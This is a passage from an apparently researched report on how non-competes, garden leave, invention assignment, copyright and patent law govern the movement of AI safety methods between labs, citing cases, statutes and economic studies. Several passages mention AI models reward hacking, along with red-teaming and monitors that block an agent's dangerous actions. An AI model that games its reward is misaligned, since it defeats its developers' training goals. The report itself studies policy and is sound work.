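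In the running example, the researcher can therefore resign from Lab A on a Friday and start at Lab B the following Monday. Lab A probably could not get the same delay by requiring her to serve six months of garden leave, since a California court could treat that as a non-compete.

The ban also applies to agreements signed outside California. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5*, in force since 2024, a contract that is void under the ban is unenforceable "regardless of where and when the contract was signed". An employer that tries to enforce one commits a civil violation, and the worker can sue. A related statute limits employers' use of courts and laws outside California. According to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), a law firm's guide for employers, that statute doesn't protect employees whose own lawyers negotiated the contract, which might well include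 senior AI researchers.

Courts elsewhere don't have to follow California's rule against non-competes. In *DraftKings v. Hermalyn* (2024), a federal appeals court in Boston upheld an order barring a sports-betting executive from competing with DraftKings anywhere in the United States for one year, even though he had moved to California to join a competitor. His contract was governed by Massachusetts law, which allows some non-competes. A researcher who left Lab A's London office for San Francisco could face a similar order from an English court.

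Washington, home of Microsoft and Amazon, will soon adopt California's position. For now, an employer there can enforce a reasonable non-compete against someone who earns more than $100,000 a year, a threshold that the state adjusts annually and that nearly every frontier AI researcher exceeds. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 1155* (2026) will void all employment non-competes from June 30, 2027, including those that workers signed earlier. By October 1 of that year, employers must make reasonable efforts to notify the people affected.

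The new Washington law also covers terms that make people repay or forfeit money because they took another lawful job. According to Cooley's *What Employers Should Know About Washington's New Ban on Noncompete Agreements* (2026), these can include agreements on sign-on and retention bonuses. Confidentiality agreements and narrow non-solicitation clauses remain lawful.

Faegre Drinker's *Washington State Bans All Noncompete Agreements Effective June 30, 2027* (2026) lists Minnesota, North Dakota and Oklahoma as the other states with bans. Most of the rest enforce non-competes that a court considers reasonable. Florida instead passed a law in 2025 that allows restrictions of up to four years on some highly paid staff.

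### The failed national ban

In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a rule that would have imposed a ban close to California's nationwide. The FTC estimated that about 30 million Americans, or one worker in five, had a non-compete. The rule would have cancelled nearly all of these and forbidden new ones. Its exception for senior executives applied only to those who earned more than $151,164 and held "policy-making" positions, according to *FTC drops appeal, vacate non-compete ban*, a notice from the car dealers' association NIADA. Few safety researchers would have held such positions.

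Judge Ada Brown, of the federal court in northern Texas, set the rule aside in August 2024, before it took effect. She held that Congress had not given the FTC authority to issue it. In September 2025 the FTC, under a new chairman, voted 3–1 to drop its appeal. Ferguson (2025), in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, called the rule plainly illegal but agreed that non-competes "can be pernicious" and promised to challenge harmful ones case by case.

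The FTC's cases so far have involved workers very different from frontier AI researchers. In April 2026 it ordered the pest-control company Rollins to stop enforcing non-competes against more than 18,000 employees, who typically couldn't work in the industry within 75 miles of a Rollins branch for two years. An earlier order freed nearly 1,800 workers at a pet cremation business from non-competes. In *FTC Orders Rollins, Inc. to Void Employee Non-Competes, Signaling Broader Crackdown*, Akin expects more enforcement where companies impose standard terms on low-paid staff or on people without access to trade secrets. Frontier researchers are well paid and have extensive access to trade secrets, so this policy probably poses little risk to AI labs in states that allow non-competes.

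### Reasonableness and reform in the UK

No UK statute regulates non-competes in employment contracts. Under case law, judges enforce a non-compete only if it protects a legitimate business interest and is reasonable in scope, duration and geographical area, as Ward Hadaway's *Restrictive covenants and reform* summarises. Trade secrets are a legitimate interest, so a lab could make a fair case for keeping someone who knows its current training recipe away from a rival lab for six months. It would struggle to justify two years, or a clause that covered all work on AI.

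English judges can delete excessive words from a non-compete if the rest still makes sense, but they won't rewrite it. In *Tillman v Egon Zehnder* (2019), the Supreme Court removed two words that would have stopped a recruiter from owning shares in a competitor, which made the rest of her six-month non-compete enforceable. A researcher can't easily predict how a court will rule, and many people will wait out a clause that a court would have struck down. The UK government has given this as one of its reasons for reform.

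Ministers have considered changing the law for a decade. A 2016 review called these restrictions "a valuable and necessary tool", according to CMS's *UK Government re-opens the potential for legislating on employee non-compete clauses*. In 2023 the Conservative government announced a three-month cap, according to Lewis Silkin's *Options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025), but never enacted it. Under Labour, the Department for Business and Trade's working paper *Reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) set out options including a time limit and an outright ban.

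Another of those options, a ban on non-competes below a salary threshold, would do little for AI researchers. One suggested threshold is £125,140 (Global Workplace Insider, *Government consults on major reform of non-compete clauses*, 2025), and many researchers at frontier labs earn more. The UK's competition regulator, the CMA (2026), supports combining a threshold with a statutory time limit for people above it. The effect on highly paid safety researchers would then depend on the length of that limit.

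Pressure for a full ban came partly from AI start-ups. Twenty-two founders and executives signed an open letter in September 2026 opposing non-competes, long notice periods and garden leave (Koopman, 2026, *End the non-competes! Tech bosses warn 'unfair' rules are choking UK growth*). They called labour mobility "a classic collective action problem", because a company that drops its restrictions can lose staff to competitors that keep theirs. They also warned that companies would turn to other restraints if the government dealt only with non-competes.

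On October 9 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation and said some companies had gone "too far", according to *Non-compete clauses which ‘trap’ workers to be prevented under new law* (James, 2026). His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would also look at long notice periods, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи* (Сизов, 2026).

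The details remain unsettled. Littler's *UK Government Promises Reform of Non-Compete Clauses* describes a plan to "restrict" the clauses, while some headlines describe a ban. Ingham's *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely* (2026) reports that finance and consulting groups asked for reform instead of abolition. The autumn Budget gave employers little clarity, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*. In early November, Ward-Brennan's *Consultancies vulnerable as government plots non-compete axe* (2026) still described the proposals as upcoming. The reasonableness test applies until Parliament acts.

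China's Labour Contract Law allows non-competes of up to two years for senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality. The employer must pay monthly compensation for as long as the restriction lasts.

### Google DeepMind's year of leave

The best-known example from a frontier lab is Google DeepMind, which is based in London. In April 2025 Business Insider reported, citing four former employees, that some UK staff could not work for a competitor for up to 12 months after they stopped working at Google. DeepMind had put some of them on extended paid garden leave, according to the extract on Slashdot. According to heise online's summary of the report, *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*, six months was common, even for some people who had worked on the Gemini models, and senior researchers had terms of a year. Google told Business Insider that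 its rules were standard market practice.

Shortly before, Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director, had written on X that DeepMind staff got in touch every week, in despair, to ask how to escape their notice periods and non-competes. De Freitas was by then a vice president at Microsoft AI, which wanted to hire such people, so the complaint was not neutral. But it fits what the former employees said. One of them described a year as "forever in AI", according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*, and asked who would sign someone who couldn't start for that long.

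These terms have not kept people at DeepMind. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI, according to data from the company Zeki reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). The figures cover staff worldwide, including in California, and don't record how long anyone waited before starting a new job, so people who left the London office may still have waited a long time.

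### What a gap does to a safety method

In 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February, o3 in April, GPT-5 in August and GPT-5.1 in November. That is roughly one major model every three months, and the pace has not slowed since. If Lab B keeps a similar pace, it will release about two models during the researcher's restriction if it lasts six months, and about four if it lasts a year.

A waiting period would affect the five items in the running example differently. Lab B can read the published paper on its first day, and may learn the general idea from someone else before she arrives. The exact data mix and settings probably lose value fastest, because Lab A tuned them for a model it will have replaced by then. Knowledge of what failed may stay useful longer, since a penalty scheme that made one model timid could easily do the same to the next. The test set should stay at Lab A however long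 she waits.

While the restriction lasts, Lab B mostly loses access to her judgement about which experiments to run, which trade secret law never restricted. After it ends, her NDA and trade secret law still apply to whatever remains confidential.

The effect of the delay depends on Lab B's own staff. A large team might solve reward hacking on its own within six months, while a small lab could release several models that still reward hack in that time. If the delayed method is the bioweapons classifier, each model released without it could put the public at risk.

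Google's publication policy is a rough guide to how long a lab thinks it needs to keep research secret. According to Nolan, the Financial Times reported in 2025 that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers. If six months is enough to protect an idea Google plans to publish, a one-year restriction seems long for a researcher whose main asset is experience. Google could reply that it embargoes only what it is willing to reveal eventually, and that its senior staff also know things it would never publish.

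### The employers' case

Employers value non-competes partly because compliance is easy to check. Lab A can far more easily find out whether a former researcher has started work at Lab B than whether she is steering experiments there away from a variant that failed at Lab A. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Washington Bans Nearly All Noncompete Agreements* (2026) warns employers that the state's ban will increase the risk of intellectual property theft. Washington's legislators thought that businesses had "more specific and effective legal means" of protecting trade secrets, but those means, though more specific, are less effective than a non-compete when a researcher quietly uses what she remembers.

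A waiting period might also prevent lawsuits over secrets. By the time a researcher from Lab A starts at Lab B, some of what she remembers is out of date, so Lab A has less reason to sue and Lab B has less reason to keep her away from its reward hacking team. xAI and Apple both sued OpenAI in California, where neither could have used a non-compete. That may be a sign that companies sue more when they can't impose a waiting period, but much of the industry is in California anyway. Non-competes also cause disputes. The FTC alleged that Rollins had sent former employees hundreds of threatening letters and filed several lawsuits over its non-competes.

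Employers can also argue that they would share more with staff who couldn't leave directly for a competitor. Defenders of strong trade secret law make the same prediction, but it is weaker for non-competes. OpenAI and Anthropic built their safety teams in California without enforceable non-competes, so a lab can evidently give researchers wide access without one.

Garden leave answers the complaint that workers bear the cost of the delay, since the employer pays them while they wait, but it doesn't get a method to Lab B any sooner. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, predicts that British companies will use garden leave more if the government bans non-competes. In that case, a ban could leave researchers better paid while they wait without letting them start their new jobs any earlier.

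### Universities, non-profits and government

A typical non-compete would not stop the researcher from joining a university, because a university doesn't sell AI models in competition with Lab A. A clause against working for any organisation that develops AI could, as written, cover a university laboratory, although an English court might refuse to enforce a clause that broad. A joint appointment at a university and a competing company would be riskier.

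Non-profit status does not settle whether an employer is a competitor, since OpenAI began as a non-profit. METR assesses other developers' models, so Lab A would have trouble calling it a competitor. LawZero researches how to build its own AI systems, which gives Lab A a somewhat better argument if the clause covers research as well as sales. Moving to a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models and doesn't market them, is about as safe as moving to a university.

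Garden leave is a greater obstacle to all of these moves because it applies whether or not the new employer competes with Lab A. The researcher is still on Lab A's staff and needs its permission to start anywhere else. If she started without it, an English court might not stop her. In *Provident Financial Group v Hayward*, from the late 1980s, the Court of Appeal refused to hold a finance director to the rest of his notice because his new job posed no serious threat to his old employer. Lab A might have a better case against a university group that planned to publish her work on reward hacking, since Lab A's competitors would read the paper.

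## Who owns the method: invention assignment, copyright and patents

After the researcher starts her new job, Lab A may still own the method she worked on, and it may try to claim things she invents later. Ownership determines who may patent a method, license it or release the code. If the owner patents the method, the patent also binds people who never learned anything about it in confidence.

### Why the wording of an assignment matters

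In the United States, an invention belongs to the person who made it unless she has agreed to transfer it. A job alone doesn't transfer it, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Board of Trustees of the Leland Stanford Junior University v. Roche* (2011), so labs ask new staff to sign an invention assignment. The assignment transfers only whatever rights exist in the invention, so if the general idea behind the reward hacking fix is neither secret nor patented, Lab A gets nothing it can enforce.

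A few words in two agreements decided the Stanford case. Mark Holodniy joined the university around 1988 as a research fellow and signed a form in which he would "agree to assign" his inventions to it. He knew little about PCR, a technique for copying DNA, so his supervisor arranged for him to work at Cetus, the small California company that had developed it. Cetus first made him sign a visitor's agreement in which he wrote that he "will assign and do hereby assign" to the company whatever he invented as a consequence of his access.

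Over nine months, Holodniy and Cetus staff devised a way to measure the amount of HIV in a patient's blood. He took it back to Stanford, which refined it and obtained three patents. Roche bought Cetus's PCR business and sold HIV tests based on the procedure. When Stanford sued in 2005, Roche replied that it was a co-owner.

The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, agreed with Roche. It read "agree to assign" as a promise to transfer rights later and "do hereby assign" as a transfer already made. Stanford's agreement came first, and Holodniy later signed a further assignment to Stanford, but by then he had no rights left to give. Stanford lost because it couldn't sue without its co-owner.

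The Supreme Court did not review that reading of the contracts. It decided only that the Bayh-Dole Act, which governs inventions made with federal research money, doesn't automatically give universities ownership of them. Justice Breyer, in dissent, called the wording rule "a technical drafting trap for the unwary", according to Mondaq's *Invention Assignment Following Stanford v. Roche* (2011). Davis Wright Tremaine (2011) counted three justices who thought a future case could still challenge the rule. The Federal Circuit applied the rule in *Omni MedSci v. Apple* (2021), holding that a University of Michigan bylaw, under which inventions "shall be the property of the University", did not automatically transfer a professor's patents.

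### People with two employers

AI researchers often hold both a university post and a company post. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used one model to write test questions that provoke harmful answers from another. Its first author was affiliated with both DeepMind and New York University. If a researcher in that position has signed "agree to assign" with the university and "do hereby assign" with the lab, the lab owns her inventions as soon as she makes them. If both contracts say "do hereby assign", the one she signed first normally prevails.

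The same can happen to a visiting academic or a doctoral student on a summer internship. Suppose Lab A lets a university group study an unreleased model, and each visitor clicks through an access agreement. A student who thinks of a better fix for reward hacking during the visit may have assigned it to Lab A by accepting the agreement. Her university might then need a licence to keep working on the idea.

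A method spreads more easily under joint ownership. In the US, each co-owner of a patent may use and license it without asking the other, so the university could license the fix to Lab B over Lab A's objection. In the UK, it would need Lab A's consent. Federal funding can also help, because when a university owns an invention it made with federal money, the government gets a free licence to use it and can sometimes require that others be given a licence. But the Bayh-Dole Act applies only to inventions that belong to the funded institution, so the government can lose those rights too if the assignment form is weak.

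### Weekend projects

California limits what an assignment clause can cover. Section 2870 of its Labor Code exempts an invention that an employee developed entirely on her own time, without the employer's equipment, supplies, facilities or trade secrets (FindLaw, *California Code, Labor Code*). Two exceptions still let the employer claim most of these inventions. The first covers inventions that relate to its business or to research that it is doing or demonstrably expects to do, and the second covers those that result from the employee's work for the employer.

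As Micheli (2024) explains in *Employee Inventions*, section 2871 forbids employers to insist on a broader clause. They may still require staff to disclose in confidence everything they invent while employed. Under section 2872, employers must give written notice of the exemption, and employees who rely on it must prove they qualify. Universities in the state use the same rule. Caltech, for example, reproduces section 2870 in its patent and copyright agreement.

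Suppose the researcher, while still at Lab A, spent her weekends building a tool that searches practice environments for loopholes. She used her own laptop and paid for the computing herself. She meets every condition of the exemption but still loses the tool, because reward hacking is part of Lab A's research. Farella Braun + Martel's *Brilliant Idea. Now Who Owns the Patent?* reports that courts tend to read "related to" the employer's business broadly. It cites *Cubic v. Marty* (1986), in which a company that made training systems for military pilots won the rights to an employee's electronic warfare simulator.

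A company that sells general-purpose AI has a very broad business. The researcher could probably keep a new design for a bicycle lock, but she would have a harder time keeping software that checks medical records if Lab A sells its models to hospitals. A safety researcher's side projects are usually about AI safety, so section 2870 protects almost none of what she would most want to give away. Her practical remedy is to get a written release from Lab A before she starts.

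In the UK, ownership depends on the employee's job rather than the employer's business. Under the Patents Act 1977, an employer owns what staff invent in the course of their normal duties, if those duties could reasonably be expected to result in an invention. A contract can't reduce the employee's rights in any other invention. A policy analyst in a lab's London office who thought of a training method at home might well own it, but a research scientist paid to develop training methods would not.

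### Inventions after she leaves

Some employers also claim what people invent after leaving. Richard Alleshouse designed water-park surfing attractions for a California company, Wave Loch. His contract required him, even after he left, to assign to the company any invention "suggested by" his work or "in any way connected" to its existing or contemplated business. He left on August 3, 2012, and began a notebook of product ideas the next day. By the end of October, he and a partner had filed the applications that led to three patents. Wave Loch's successor sued for ownership and won at trial.

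The Federal Circuit reversed that judgment in *Whitewater West Industries v. Alleshouse* (2020), holding that the clause was void under section 16600, California's ban on restraints on lawful work. Anyone in Alleshouse's position would have gained specialised knowledge apart from any secrets, and would naturally look for work in the same field. The clause would have required him or a new employer to give up the patents on a wide range of later inventions, with no limit on time or place. Whitewater worried that dishonest employees would hold back their best ideas until they had left, but the judges replied that disclosure requirements and the duty of loyalty could deal with that.

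The ruling has limits. Both sides accepted that Alleshouse had conceived the inventions after leaving and had used nothing confidential. No California state court had decided the point, so the Federal Circuit had to predict how the state's highest court would rule. The Federal Circuit also distinguished *Stanford v. Roche*, because Holodniy had been a visitor under an arrangement between two institutions, and California judges are less strict about agreements between businesses. A university researcher who signs a lab's access agreement may therefore have less protection than the lab's own former employees.

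For the researcher at Lab B, the date of the idea matters most. If she works out an improved penalty scheme in her second week there, Lab A can't claim it through a clause like Alleshouse's. If she had the complete scheme in mind before leaving Lab A and only wrote it down at Lab B, she conceived it at Lab A, and the ordinary assignment applies. Elsewhere, she may have to wait longer before her new ideas are free of Lab A's claims. In *Ingersoll-Rand v. Ciavatta* (1988), New Jersey's highest court accepted that a reasonable clause of this type could be enforceable, although it refused to enforce the one in that case.

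### What copyright covers

Copyright protects code, text and some datasets, but not the method they describe. Section 102(b) of the federal Copyright Act excludes any "idea, procedure, process, system, [or] method of operation". Lab A owns the copyright in what its staff write as part of their jobs, even without an assignment clause, so the researcher may not take the training code to Lab B or retype long stretches of it from memory. But copyright wouldn't stop a colleague from writing new code from her description of the method, as in a clean-room procedure.

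Copyright protection for datasets is less certain. The proportions in a data mix are facts, and American copyright protects a collection of facts only if someone selected or arranged them with some originality. In *Feist* (1991), the Supreme Court refused to protect an alphabetical telephone directory, however much work had gone into it. The tasks in Lab A's test set are better protected, since people wrote them. Tasks that a model generated with little human contribution may have no copyright, because American law requires a human author.

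The EU and the UK also have a database right, which lasts 15 years and protects a substantial investment in gathering or checking data. European judges have held that money spent creating the data doesn't count. A test set that Lab A's staff invented might therefore fall outside the right, while a large collection of real examples of cheating from many sources could qualify. Foley & Lardner's *Global AI Patent Surge* (2026) describes trade secrecy as often the most natural protection for private datasets, but calls the legal tools imperfect.

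### What a patent covers, and who may experiment

A patent's owner publishes a description of the invention and in exchange gets exclusive rights, but only over what is in the claims, the short numbered statements at the end of the patent. The claims are usually much narrower than the description. A competitor who gets the same result with a method the claims don't cover doesn't infringe.

Lab A must also file in time. In the United States, an inventor has a year after publishing a paper to apply for a patent, but in Europe publishing before filing normally rules out a patent.

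Many software patents fail because the law excludes abstract ideas. Under *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), judges first ask whether a claim is directed to an abstract idea. If it is, they look for an inventive concept that amounts to more than running the idea on an ordinary computer. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), the Federal Circuit applied this test to machine learning and rejected patents on using standard techniques to schedule television broadcasts and events. Later that year, a Patent Office panel overturned an eligibility objection to a DeepMind application for training a model on new tasks without damaging its performance on old ones, because the panel saw an improvement in how the model itself worked. Lab A would probably fail if it claimed "penalising a model for cheating", but would have a better chance if it claimed a specific series of training steps.

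Universities have no general right to use patented methods for research. John Madey, a physicist, owned patents on equipment in his laser laboratory at Duke University. Duke kept using the equipment after he resigned, and he sued. In *Madey v. Duke* (2002), the Federal Circuit limited the research exemption to use "for amusement, to satisfy idle curiosity, or for strictly philosophical inquiry". Research and teaching count as a university's business, so its non-profit status doesn't exempt it.

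An American university that trained a model with Lab A's patented fix would therefore infringe, even if it only wanted to check that the fix worked. The UK and most of the EU allow experiments on a patented invention, so a British group could test whether Lab A's method worked as described. It would need a licence to use the method as a routine tool in other research.

### The patents labs hold

The leading AI developers differ greatly in how much they patent. Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026) reports that Google filed 671 AI patent applications in the US in 2025, OpenAI filed 27, Anthropic filed 7, and DeepSeek and xAI filed none. WIPO's *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity* describes OpenAI's patent portfolio as modest, though growing. Applications usually stay confidential for about 18 months, so public records omit the newest ones.

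PatentVest's *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026) sorted OpenAI's 69 patent families (groups of filings on one invention) and concluded that none covers an alignment method. It found that OpenAI patents features competitors can watch and copy, and keeps what they can't see secret. Its own list nevertheless includes several safety methods in the wider sense:

- An application for a classifier that flags sexual, hateful, violent and self-harm content. OpenAI has described what appears to be the same system in *A holistic approach to undesired content detection in the real world* (2024).
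- A granted patent on removing personal information from text, in which a large model teaches a smaller one which names are private.
- An application for an agent that operates a computer, with a check that reads the agent's account of its next action and blocks dangerous ones.

In June 2025 Google obtained a patent closer to the running example, US patent 12,327,421, on using automatically discovered failures to improve neural networks. Patent Leaderboard's *Saffron Shan Huang* lists four inventors, all of whom were among the red teaming paper's nine authors, so the patent probably grew out of that work. IPqwery, a patent database, also lists DeepMind filings on training with preference feedback and on "conformal abstention", a way for a model to decline questions it is likely to get wrong. PatentVest attributes only about one of Anthropic's roughly 17 patent families to the company's own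 work, and that one covers a computer-using agent.

No publicly reported lawsuit appears to enforce a leading lab's patent on a safety method. That may be partly because labs that sue risk countersuits.

### The five items

| Item | Assignment | Copyright | Patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. General idea | Lab A owns any rights, but there may be none | None | Probably too abstract |
| 2. Data mix and settings | Lab A owns them | Covers the files, not the numbers | Possible as part of a specific training process |
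| 3. Failed variants | Lab A owns the records | Covers written reports, not the findings | Little reason to seek one |
| 4. Test set | Lab A owns it | Covers tasks that people wrote | Not for the tasks, perhaps for a way of generating them |
| 5. Published paper | Lab A keeps any patent rights | Covers text and figures, not the method | Possible if Lab A filed in time |

The entries are the same if she joins an American university. Item 5 could surprise her most there, because she is free to read, teach and criticise the paper but could infringe a patent by running the method it describes.

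### Whether a patent spreads a method better than secrecy

A patent is better for spreading knowledge of a method. Lab A has to describe the fix well enough for a skilled person to use it, and once the description is public, the researcher can discuss everything in it with her colleagues at Lab B. But publication after 18 months is slow for this industry. At its 2025 pace, OpenAI would release about six major models in that time.

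The description may also leave out the most useful numbers. American applicants are supposed to disclose the best version they know, but since 2011 a patent can't be invalidated for failing to do so. Lab A could publish broad ranges and keep its tuned data mix secret. Some engineers also avoid reading competitors' patents, because a company that infringes knowingly risks up to triple damages.

A patent can restrict other labs' use of a method more than secrecy does, because trade secret law lets a lab use what it discovers independently and patent law doesn't. If Lab A patents its fix, Lab B generally needs a licence to use it, even if Lab B's own staff found the same fix. This is a real obstacle because frontier labs work on many of the same problems at the same time, and few training methods will still be useful when a patent expires.

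In practice, a patent may exclude fewer people than this suggests. Patent holders can't easily detect competitors' use of a method, and since *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006) American judges have had to consider the public interest before ordering an infringer to stop. They could let Lab B pay a royalty to use a patented bioweapons classifier, as they might for one protected as a trade secret. Experience in biology is also mildly reassuring. In a 2005 survey of American biomedical researchers, John Walsh and colleagues found that patents hardly ever delayed academic projects. Other laboratories' refusals to share materials were a more common obstacle.

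Whether a patent is better than secrecy probably depends on which of the two safety methods it covers. Every frontier lab is looking for a fix for reward hacking, so a patent that Lab A enforced could do more harm than secrecy. Fewer labs may develop a good bioweapons classifier on their own, so a public description of one would be worth more, even with a royalty, if it left out the details that help people evade the classifier.

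An ordinary paper can spread a method sooner than a patent can. Perez and colleagues published their red teaming method in February 2022, more than three years before Google obtained its patent, and any lab could experiment with it immediately. A later patent can still restrict a published method, unless the owner promises not to enforce it or grants an open licence.

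## Does the law or the company's choice keep safety methods from spreading?

Trade secret, contract and patent law wouldn't stop Lab A from publishing its reward hacking fix. But if Lab A decides to keep the fix to itself, these laws let it hold former staff to that decision. So the question is how much more other labs and universities would learn if courts stopped enforcing NDAs, non-competes and trade secret claims against people who change jobs, while labs still chose what to publish.

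Nobody has run that experiment on AI labs. Economists have come closest by comparing inventors in American states that changed their rules with inventors in states that didn't.

### What happened when states changed the rules

In 1999 the law professor Ronald Gilson proposed a legal explanation for why Silicon Valley had overtaken Route 128, the technology corridor outside Boston. Massachusetts enforced non-competes and California didn't, so Californian engineers could take what they knew to a competitor or a start-up. Gilson thought California had acquired its rule by historical accident, which would support his explanation because it would mean the industry's success hadn't produced the rule.

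In 2006 Bruce Fallick and colleagues found that computer workers in California changed employers more often than those elsewhere. But regions differ in many ways, and the researchers couldn't rule out local culture as the reason.

Michigan provided a better test. In 1985 an antitrust reform also repealed the state's 80-year-old ban on non-competes, apparently without anyone noticing. More than twenty pages of legislative analysis don't mention non-competes, and two lawyers who practised there at the time remembered no campaign for the change. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2008 draft, published 2009) tracked 98,468 inventors who had patented before the repeal, in Michigan or in ten other states that didn't enforce non-competes. It counted a job change whenever an inventor's next patent belonged to a different employer.

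Outside the car industry, the rate at which Michigan inventors changed jobs fell by 19.8 percent relative to the other states, because it levelled off for some years in Michigan while it kept rising elsewhere. The effect was stronger for inventors with narrow technical specialities and for those whose work built heavily on their employer's patents. Many safety researchers probably fit at least one of these descriptions.

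Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015), in *Regional disadvantage?*, found that non-competes drove knowledge workers to states that didn't enforce them, especially workers who were more collaborative and influential. *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) found that technical professionals in Michigan became more likely to switch industries, and that those who switched earned less, which suggests their old skills were less useful in the new job. A safety researcher who can't join a rival lab might likewise move to San Francisco, or give up safety work for a year or for good.

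Newer studies each draw on many changes in the law. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, scored how readily every state enforced non-competes in each year from 1991 to 2014. After a typical move towards stricter enforcement, a state's inventors produced 16 to 18 percent fewer patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. The effect was twice as large for patents that built on other companies' work as for patents that didn't. This is some of the best evidence that non-competes slow the spread of knowledge.

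Reinmuth and Rockall (2023), in *Innovation through Inventor Mobility*, independently reached a similar result. In their summary of the work, they report that corporate patenting fell by about 14 percent within five years of a typical tightening, and that the share of inventors changing employers fell by 31 percent. Companies also began to cite their own patents more and other companies' less. Patenting fell by 32 percent in young technical fields, against about 13 percent in older ones. AI safety is a very young field, so if the pattern holds there, the average figures understate the effect.

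The closest study of trade secret law itself concerns inevitable disclosure, the doctrine that let PepsiCo keep a former manager out of a new job. *Trade secrets and innovation* (Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay, 2018) compared inventors in states whose courts had accepted the doctrine with inventors elsewhere, using data on 353,889 people and their patents from 1976 to 2003. Acceptance cut an inventor's citation-weighted patents by 4 to 6 percent. The researchers thought the more likely reason was that people who couldn't easily leave had less reason to produce work that would impress another employer. They found no support for the alternative explanation that inventors who move less combine fewer ideas.

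Contigiani and colleagues tested something different from the non-compete studies, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. They measured how unusual each patent's mix of technologies was, and a company can learn a great deal from a new hire and still file patents with an ordinary mix. Ouellette (2018), in *Contigiani, Barankay & Hsu on the Innovation Costs of Inevitable Disclosure Doctrine*, a short notice on a patent law blog, cautions that "innovation" here means a count of patents, which is true of nearly all of this research.

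### What secrecy does for investment

Strong protection might also lead companies to develop more that is worth spreading, because they will spend more on research if competitors can't easily take the results. Png (2017), in *Law and Innovation*, studied the period from 1979 to 1998, when states were enacting the Uniform Trade Secrets Act. The average maker of computers and office equipment did 3.1 percent more research and development, and the average drug company 3.2 percent more. Makers of soap and industrial machinery showed no significant change.

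Johnson and colleagues found something similar for non-competes. Stricter enforcement led companies to invest more in research and other intangible assets, but these companies patented less. The extra investment didn't make up for the loss of people and ideas from outside.

A company with better legal protection for its secrets may patent less without inventing less. Png's *Secrecy and Patents* (2017) associates the uniform act with 38.6 percent fewer patents after one year, a drop far too large to be explained by less invention when research spending was rising. Johnson and colleagues checked for this problem by looking at drug and medical device makers, which patent almost everything because competitors can take their products apart. Those companies also patented less under stricter non-competes, so at least part of the decline in patents reflected a decline in invention.

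The switch to secrecy itself hinders the spread of safety methods, since outsiders can read a patent. But companies can also switch from secrecy to patents. Kang and Lee (2022), in *How innovating firms manage knowledge leakage*, found that companies facing a greater threat of departures filed more patents, accepting public disclosure in return for legal protection. If Lab A could no longer count on its former researcher's silence, it might patent the reward hacking fix, or publish it and take the credit, before she told Lab B.

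### How much of this applies to safety research

Much of the frontier AI industry is in California, which does not enforce non-competes or recognize the inevitable disclosure doctrine. Abolishing both everywhere would therefore change nothing for a researcher moving between San Francisco labs. The non-compete estimates are more relevant to Google DeepMind's London office, where non-competes apply and a ban would probably let researchers move more often and sooner.

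In California, trade secret law and NDAs still bar employees from disclosing or using secrets. None of these studies measures what happens without that duty. Png compared stronger trade secret protection with weaker, and the companies in the non-compete studies could always rely on trade secret law. A lab that lost both non-competes and trade secret protection might react much more drastically, for example by letting each researcher see only a small part of a training run.

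Patents are also a poor proxy for safety methods. Companies don't patent lists of failed penalty schemes or better internal test sets, though they might patent the reward hacking fix. Patent data also misses job changes by inventors who don't patent again.

The investment results probably apply less well to safety research than the mobility results do. Labs fund safety work partly to satisfy regulators and to attract staff who care about it, and those motives don't depend on keeping the results from competitors. Weaker secrecy would therefore probably reduce safety research less than it would reduce drug development. This is less clear for dual-use methods, since labs expect to profit from them.

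Together, the studies give good reason to believe that restraints on employee movement slow the spread of knowledge. They don't show how large the effect is for AI safety, so applying the 16 to 18 percent figure to Lab A would be a guess.

### What lab staff have reported

Evidence from inside the labs is mostly testimony, and it conflicts. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, collected several accounts of OpenAI. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of its safety work went unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of the work relevant to extinction-level risks did get published, but conceded that a colleague who felt pressure more easily might disagree. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance on several projects that drew attention to such risks. A former policy researcher said it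 was much harder to publish work that described a problem without offering a solution.

These people may all be right. French-Owen was mainly talking about practical work on problems such as hate speech and abuse, while Gao meant catastrophic risk, and a big company has many teams with different managers. Some of the accounts were also old by the time the post appeared. One former employee recalled that the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling highly capable models, was mostly free to publish, but OpenAI had disbanded that team in 2024.

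A senior Anthropic employee said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research, though not all of it, even at a commercial cost. Another told the post's writer in 2025 that researchers were very free to publish but weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

That effort is one of several innocent explanations in the post, and the writer suspects that they account for most unpublished safety work. Teams under pressure to ship a model don't stop to write papers. A lot of safety engineering consists of small improvements to known techniques, which nobody thinks are worth publishing. The post also lists less innocent motives. A lab might want to be known as the only safe one, or to be ahead when regulation tightens. It might even suppress a technique that works but costs too much, so that nobody can ask why the lab doesn't use it.

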